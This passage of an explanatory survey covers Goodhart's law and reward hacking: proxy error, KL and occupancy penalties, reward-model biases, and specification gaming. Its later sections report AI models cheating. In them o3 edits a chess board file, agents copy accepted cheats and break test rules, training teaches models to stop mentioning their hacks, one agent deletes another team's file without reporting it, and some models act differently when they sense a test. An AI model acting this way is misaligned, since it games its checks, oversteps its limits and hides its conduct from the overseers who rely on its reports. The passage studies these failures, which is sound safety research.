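This reassuring result depends on how the proxy's error is distributed. The proxy is M = G + X, where G is the target and X is an error independent of it. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. One example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks much like a normal distribution but produces extreme values far more often. The two columns of the table differ only in the distribution of the error;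 in both, the target is normal and its correlation with the proxy is 0.9.

| How rare the proxy score is | Expected target value, normal error | Expected target value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 in a million | 4.3 | 0.1 |

With heavy-tailed error, the one-in-a-million score is about 29 standard deviations of the target. A target value that high is practically impossible, so the score almost certainly comes from a huge error, and the candidate itself is probably ordinary. A search through a hundred candidates would show no difference between the two columns, but with heavy-tailed error, searching through a million would give a worse result than searching through a hundred.

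Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. If the error is independent of the target, heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the target, then the expected target value of candidates scoring above a threshold returns to the average over all candidates as the threshold rises. If the tail of the error falls faster than any exponential and the target has no upper limit, that expected value grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that the correlation can also reverse, so that higher scores among the top candidates go with lower target values, when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the target's.

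Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way of training chatbots. Developers first train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To limit the harm from errors in the reward model, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

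KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the original probability of answer x and P(x) the new one.

This penalty fails when rewards are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³, so that one of the original model's answers in a million gets more than 100. If the trained model gives such answers 1% of the time, its average reward rises by more than 1, with a KL divergence of about 0.08. It can get the same increase by giving answers with rewards above 10,000 just 0.01% of the time, with a divergence of only about 0.0017. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. Such a policy almost always answers as the original model would, so the true value of its answers need not improve. The theorem does not show that training would find such a policy.

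The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not appear to have this problem. Rewards for answers written by a language model were roughly normally distributed. An automated search for high-scoring strings of tokens found only strings with modest rewards, which the language model would almost never produce. Using the best string 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a divergence of 13.

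Yet optimisation against reward models does go wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large reward model to stand in for the true reward and optimised language models against smaller ones. As the language model moved further from its starting point, the large model's score first rose and then fell. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happens because the error depends on quality. In their example, the target is normally distributed and the error averages zero at every quality level, but only candidates within one standard deviation of the average have any error. Extreme scores then come from near-average candidates, so the expected target value falls back to the average even without heavy tails.

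### Correlation under a reference policy

A definition of a hackable proxy has to exclude objectives that were never reasonable. The exact opposite of the true reward, for example, gives bad results when optimised, but it is not a proxy in any useful sense. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition on a *reference policy*, an existing way of behaving such as typical human driving. A proxy reward has to have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under this policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

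Their traffic simulation contains a few autonomous cars among many human drivers. The true reward depends on everybody's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In normal traffic the two agree well, since commutes are short when cars move fast. When the researchers trained the autonomous cars to maximise average speed, they blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moved freely, but the cars behind them on the ramps did not move. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so this behaviour had almost no influence on the original correlation.

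A drawback of this definition is that a policy that exploits the proxy does not count as hacking if it still does slightly better than the reference policy, however much better it could have done.

Laidlaw and colleagues also used the correlation to derive a guarantee. Let g be the gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Let χ² measure how far the new policy's *occupancy* (how often it reaches each situation and takes each action there) differs from that of the reference policy. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

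(1/r) × (g − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

If r = 0.9, the proxy gain g = 1 and χ² = 2, the true gain is at least 0.43. If the same proxy gain requires χ² = 10, the bound is negative, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. The remedy is therefore to maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ².

The usual KL penalty compares the actions two policies choose in the same situation, so it can miss harm that builds up over time. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step led to blood sugar levels far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy captures this change because it also compares the situations the policies reach.

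The table shows the true reward in five environments, where higher is better. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns. In diabetes care, it prioritizes saving money on insulin. In the tomato garden, a robot gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered. For the language model, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

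| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes care (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
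| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a penalty, every optimised policy did worse than the reference policy. The occupancy penalty made a large difference in diabetes care and the tomato garden. For the language model, penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent, and the small advantage of χ² over KL is within the variation between runs. In the pandemic simulation, the penalty prevented hacking but recovered only about a tenth of the gain available from the true reward. These figures are optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to set the strength of each penalty, and a designer would not normally know the true reward.

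Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, went further and asked how badly a policy could do under any true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their algorithm looks for the policy with the best worst case. In the same units, the guaranteed gain is

rg − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

Subtracting g² makes sense because a policy cannot raise the proxy by g without changing its occupancy by at least g², so only the rest of the change can conceal harm. With r = 0.9, g = 1 and χ² = 2, the guarantee improves slightly, from 0.43 to 0.46.

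In the same five environments, the new policies had better worst-case rewards than the earlier method's and a competitive true reward. Some of the difference came from estimating occupancy more carefully, since the earlier method also improved when Liu and colleagues trained its estimator for longer. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and identifies which weights would hurt the policy most. That helps a designer find a proxy's weak points, but the version lost much of its advantage when the true reward contained features outside the known set. Both versions need a value for r, which nobody can measure directly while the true reward is unknown.

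Another approach is to correct the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train a policy on the proxy, then ask a person to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. When the person's preference contradicts the proxy, the method mainly lowers the reward for the behaviour the person rejected, then trains a new policy and repeats. This resembles counterexample-guided synthesis, with the optimised policy's behaviour providing the counterexamples. On several reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat methods that learn a reward from scratch, with substantially fewer comparisons.

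Designing the reward by search does not remove this problem. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), a search tuned twelve parameters of an agent's reward function, but the tuned function failed when the environment contained a shortcut that was absent during the search.

### A proxy that leaves something out

Optimisation can do harm even without measurement error. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, the state of the world is a list of n features, such as the amounts of happiness and beauty. True utility depends on all of these features, but the proxy depends on only some. Increasing any feature raises true utility but uses more of a limited supply of resources. Each feature has a lowest possible value.

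In this model, maximising the proxy drives every feature it omits to its minimum. If an omitted feature were higher, reducing it would free resources for a feature the proxy includes.

In Neth's example, the true utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can be negative, and the possible combinations are those with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best combination is about 3.32 of each, for a utility of 6.64. A search that maximises happiness alone ends with x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of 4.25. This is worse than starting with 3 of each, which has a utility of 6, but better than starting with 2 of each, which has a utility of 4.

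Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition, *compactness*, under which such optimisation can do harm. It requires that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach this level form a closed and bounded set when the lower limits on the features are ignored. Maximising any proxy that omits some features can then push the true utility below any chosen level, provided that at least one omitted feature can go low enough.

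Neth objects that this is the wrong condition. It is too weak to predict harm, because the example satisfies it but the world that started with 2 of each ended up better off. The loss there was limited because beauty could not go below zero. The condition is also too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value. Passing x + y through an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 leaves the ranking of states unchanged, so maximising happiness is just as harmful as before, but compactness no longer holds.

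Neth's main replacement, *actual balance*, holds if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. The world with 3 of each meets this condition, because its utility without beauty can be at most 4.25, but the world with 2 of each does not. When the condition holds, full optimisation of the proxy must eventually leave the world worse off.

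Actual balance is a better test, but it assumes much of what it is meant to explain. Once we know that optimisation minimises every omitted feature, the condition is almost the same as the claim that the result will be worse than the start. It is still useful as a prompt for people to check whether they could do without the things they are not measuring. The model also describes only the end of the process, so it can't show how much optimisation is safe.

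Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggested repeatedly changing the proxy so that it always covers the features that currently matter most and least. Neth points out that this requires measuring the features and their effect on true utility, and people use proxies because they can't do that. Neth more modestly suggests stopping whenever true utility starts to fall. This requires knowing only the direction of change, but the search may stop far from the best state.

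### What reward models wrongly prefer

Developers would rather find a reward model's errors before a language model learns to exploit them in training. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used an evolutionary search to do this for Skywork-V2-8B, which then led a standard ranking of reward models. A language model read answers alongside their rewards and proposed features that might explain high scores. Another model rewrote answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. The researchers then measured how much the feature changed the reward, and how often Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for human judgement, preferred the answer that had it. A feature counted as a bias if it raised the reward but Claude preferred the answer without it. Each round of the search kept the best candidates on these two measures and generated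 variations of them.

The search covered 20 topics and found 17 candidates in seven of them. On new prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The strangest discovery was that the reward model often gave higher scores to answers with extra spaces between words. The search reached this feature in four steps on questions about the assistant's political opinions.

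| Round | Feature | Change in reward | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalized the first two features, so a search that ranked candidates by reward alone would probably have discarded them. This search kept them because the judge penalized them so strongly.

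In a second case, involving questions about plausible events that never happened, the search turned up the hypothesis that the reward model gave higher scores to short quotations attributed to an official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias and tested answers with false but believable details of any kind. These details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the answers containing them only 15.6% of the time. The search had therefore found a correlate of the bias before anyone had identified the bias.

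With the same number of candidates, five rounds of search found more and stronger biases than proposing all the candidates at once, though each version ran only once. In a test with planted biases, the first round could find a bias even when other influences on the reward were large, but it had trouble with features that appeared in almost none or almost all of the sample answers.

Other studies from 2026 suggest that such biases are common and hard to remove. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five strong reward models and still found biases involving length, sycophancy, overconfidence, the style of particular language models and the order of answers. A simple correction to the models' internal activity reduced some of these biases but not others. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six suspected biases in another reward model, including preferences for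 redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Further training on examples designed to counter such biases improved three reward models on two tests of bias.

Reward models can get biases from pretraining as well as from human preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences in values between reward models to the language models they were built from. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from different language models on the same preference data.

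A bias in a reward model does harm only if the language model learns to exploit it during training. If a reward model favours triple spaces, for example, the language model may write them so rarely that it never gets rewarded for them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by planting a bias in the AI judge that scored answers during training, such as a preference for self-praise or a certain tone. In two of the eight settings, the language model did not learn to exploit the bias. The researchers attribute this to the favoured behaviour being rare in those kinds of text, and say the model might still have discovered it with much longer training.

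## How specification gaming resembles and differs from settling on a proxy

A language model that learns to write triple spaces because a reward model scores them higher is gaming its specification. From outside, this can look much like a search that has settled on a proxy, since the wrong behaviour gets a high score in both cases. The two differ in where the score stops matching the target.

A search usually settles on a proxy because the score does not distinguish the proxy from a better rule, or because the search cannot reach the better rule. In specification gaming, the stated objective itself rewards the wrong outcome. In a third failure, *goal misgeneralisation*, the objective was right in training, but several goals fitted it and the agent learned one that its designers did not want.

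### Would the objective give the failure full marks?

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a clear case of specification gaming. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, told language models to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won normally. In 88% of its runs it hacked the game's environment, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of its 123 runs.

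To tell the three failures apart, one can apply the stated objective to the failure itself and see whether it gets full marks.

| Failure | Example | Full marks from the stated objective? | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling on a proxy | "First smallest and last largest" accepts the list 12435 | No, once that list is in the data | Counterexamples, or a search that can reach the target |
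| Specification gaming | o3 edits the board file and wins | Yes | A better objective, or a file the model cannot edit |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The CoinRun agent runs past the coin | No, it gets no reward | Training levels in which the goals come apart |

The software that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs is harder to classify. It resembles the chess models because a rule that understated Black patients' needs fully satisfied its objective, but the software could not influence what it measured. Wrong labels create the same gap between the objective and the intended goal as a bad objective does, whether or not anything exploits it.

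*Separating cheating and aversion in task gaming* describes a borderline case. A language model was given errors to fix, along with a count of them. Whether it gave up closely tracked this count, although it never worked out how much repair work the count implied. The count is a proxy for effort, so the model could have learned a rule that training never had reason to correct. It could also be goal misgeneralisation, if avoiding long error lists happened to be rewarded during training, or specification gaming, if the training reward favoured quitting early over an honest attempt. The behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right. We would also need to know the training reward and whether the training tasks included long error lists with an easy fix, such as a single missing bracket that causes 300 errors.

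### One phenomenon or three

Specification gaming and settling on a proxy are arguably the same phenomenon, because both follow from how selection works. People have a target in mind, but they can select only by a score, and only on a limited set of situations. Selection keeps whatever scores best in those situations, without distinguishing the objective from the data.

A program that passes its tests by storing the expected outputs can be described in two ways. It is gaming the specification if the tests are the specification, but it is a proxy if the specification is "works on every input" and the tests are a sample that contains no counterexample. The code, the search and the score are the same under both descriptions. The kernels that fingerprinted their benchmark settings can also be described either way.

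For someone who only wants a valid measurement, the distinction may not matter. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, argues that violating the evaluator's intent undermines an evaluation, whatever the model intended. A loophole means the test may not measure what people think it measures, and it penalises the models that keep closest to the instructions.

The reason to distinguish specification gaming from settling on a proxy is that they need different fixes. A few training levels with the coin elsewhere helped CoinRun agents learn the right goal. A few more chess games would not stop o3 from editing the board, because editing it would win those games too. Correcting the reward would help in chess but not in CoinRun, where the reward was already right. A forward search stuck on a noisy copy of an XOR needs a different search method rather than more data or a new objective.

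Both arguments are sound. The common description explains why all these failures produce good scores, but an engineer fixing one of them still needs to know which part to change.

One failure can also lead to another. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models on examples of *reward hacking*, the usual name for specification gaming in language models, that did only minor harm. Successful hacking on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. When the training tasks included no oversight, successful hacking that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. The training examples fitted "hack when it does little harm" and "hack whenever it works" equally well. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so transfer to real work may be weaker.

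### When the searcher can state the target

A decision tree that splits on a proxy contains no other version of the target, but a language model often has one, and can describe what the user wanted while doing something else. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes one model's written reasoning: "we could fudge by making analyze worthless and always verifying as true".

Britain's AI Security Institute looked for such behaviour in cybersecurity tests. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. All five leading models cheated without being prompted to. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions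 to them.

The searches in earlier sections had little information about the target, and a single counterexample could eliminate a whole family of wrong rules. A model that already knows the rule gains less from being told it again. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, so the average pass rate was 41.5% but the rate of honest solutions was only 26.1%. The strictest instructions, which listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still had passes that involved cheating, and in four the instructions increased cheating. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's infrastructure.

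The search space also differs. A search for formulas considers only formulas. An agent with access to a computer can also search for ways to change or deceive the scorer, so its effective search space includes the objective unless somebody has put the scorer out of reach.

Rejecting a bad candidate can also backfire. An ordinary program search discards a failed candidate, but agents that share a record of their work can read it and learn the shortcut it used. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated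 after an AI reviewer had rejected one.

Cheating carried over to new problems. On a new task with an empty record, agents cheated 70% of the time if their earlier record had contained an accepted cheat, and 32% of the time if it had been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheats could spread the same way in program searches that put earlier candidates into the next prompt, though Vaid's experiments did not test such searches.

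### A penalty on mentioning shortcuts

Google's developers studied a case where the proxy was the model's own description of what it was doing. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model that takes a shortcut commonly mentions it there. In one small run, which was not part of any production model, training acted directly on this written reasoning and in effect penalized mentioning shortcuts.

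According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61% during training. Anyone who judged the run by those terms would have thought the penalty was working. But solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

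The penalty was meant to target taking a shortcut, but it was applied to a correlate, mentioning a shortcut. The correlate was good at the start, since the model mentioned 88.8% of its hacks. But the model could avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them, and only the first meant giving up the reward that shortcuts bring.

Suppose a shortcut earns an extra reward b, a mention costs c, and the model mentions a share m of its shortcuts. On average a shortcut is then worth

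b − mc.

With m at 0.888, any penalty above about 1.13b makes shortcuts unprofitable. With m at 0.636, the final share in Google's run, the penalty has to exceed about 1.57b. Training directly rewards each step towards silence, which lowers m and weakens the deterrent. At m = 0, a penalty of any size has no effect on shortcuts.

The 61% fall is in the use of certain words. The model still mentioned most of its hacks, presumably in fewer or different words. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned hacks rising from about 11 to about 46 and mentioned ones falling only from about 89 to about 80. The fourfold rise in unmentioned hacks matters more than the change in wording to anyone who relies on reading the reasoning to catch them.

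Google also had a similar run for comparison, in which mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training after the developers had hidden the reasoning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, which may have had other causes, since models often discover more shortcuts as training goes on.

This is the causal kind of Goodhart's law. It also fits two of the three failures, one at the level of the model and the other at the level of the training process. The penalty was a faulty objective, so a model that stopped mentioning the behavior was gaming it. For the training process, "don't mention it" was a rule that satisfied the penalty as well as "don't do it" did, and lost less reward.

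### Measured rates of cheating

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published comparable figures for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker's reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results for most of the other models.

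| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

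The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise, but small differences mean little. Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over scenarios also doesn't show whether a model cheats occasionally in all of them or nearly always in a few. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

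Measured cheating rates depend heavily on the choice of scenarios. Goodhart Labs, which is developing its own cheating benchmark, ran Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 on it in November 2026. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan's figures for the two models are the same (peralice, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Most of Fable 5.2's cheating came from two environments.

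The same work tested whether the model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested. In one environment built to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate was 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). These results come from one environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. On a public programming task with known flaws, Fable 5.2 cheated anyway, partly by tailoring its code to the evaluation set.

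If the result holds up, it weakens the held-out test, the main tool for exposing a proxy. A rule that checks only the ends of a list fails on 12435 whether or not it is being tested, but a model that can recognise a test may pass it and behave differently in use. Anthropic reported that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

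### What the rates leave open about intent

A cheating rate counts actions, regardless of what the agent knew. The run in which an agent deleted the other team's file counts once, whether the agent knew the file was in use and ignored that or never checked. The counts are also inexact. AISI used a language model to review the runs and treats its rates as lower bounds because the reviewer may miss some cases. NIST describes its figures as detections by its current tool, not as absolute claims about any model's behaviour.

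*Why do models task-game?*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, finds it unclear how much task-gaming reflects deceptive intent and how much comes from a heuristic that happens to deceive. Across many models, those that cheated more on long tasks also more often made up plausible answers to impossible questions, such as ones about a nonexistent command-line tool. A general habit of producing something that looks like an answer would explain both without any plan to deceive, as would differences in what developers prioritised.

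Asking the model afterwards doesn't resolve this. When AISI asked the models whether they had cheated, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Training also shapes these answers, and they may not describe what led to the action. Reasoning written before the action is better evidence, since a model that notes a rule and then breaks it has at least represented the rule. But after training like that in Google's run, a model may break a rule without mentioning it. This could be because it hid the shortcut, because it never recognised the shortcut as one, or only because training had made certain words less likely.
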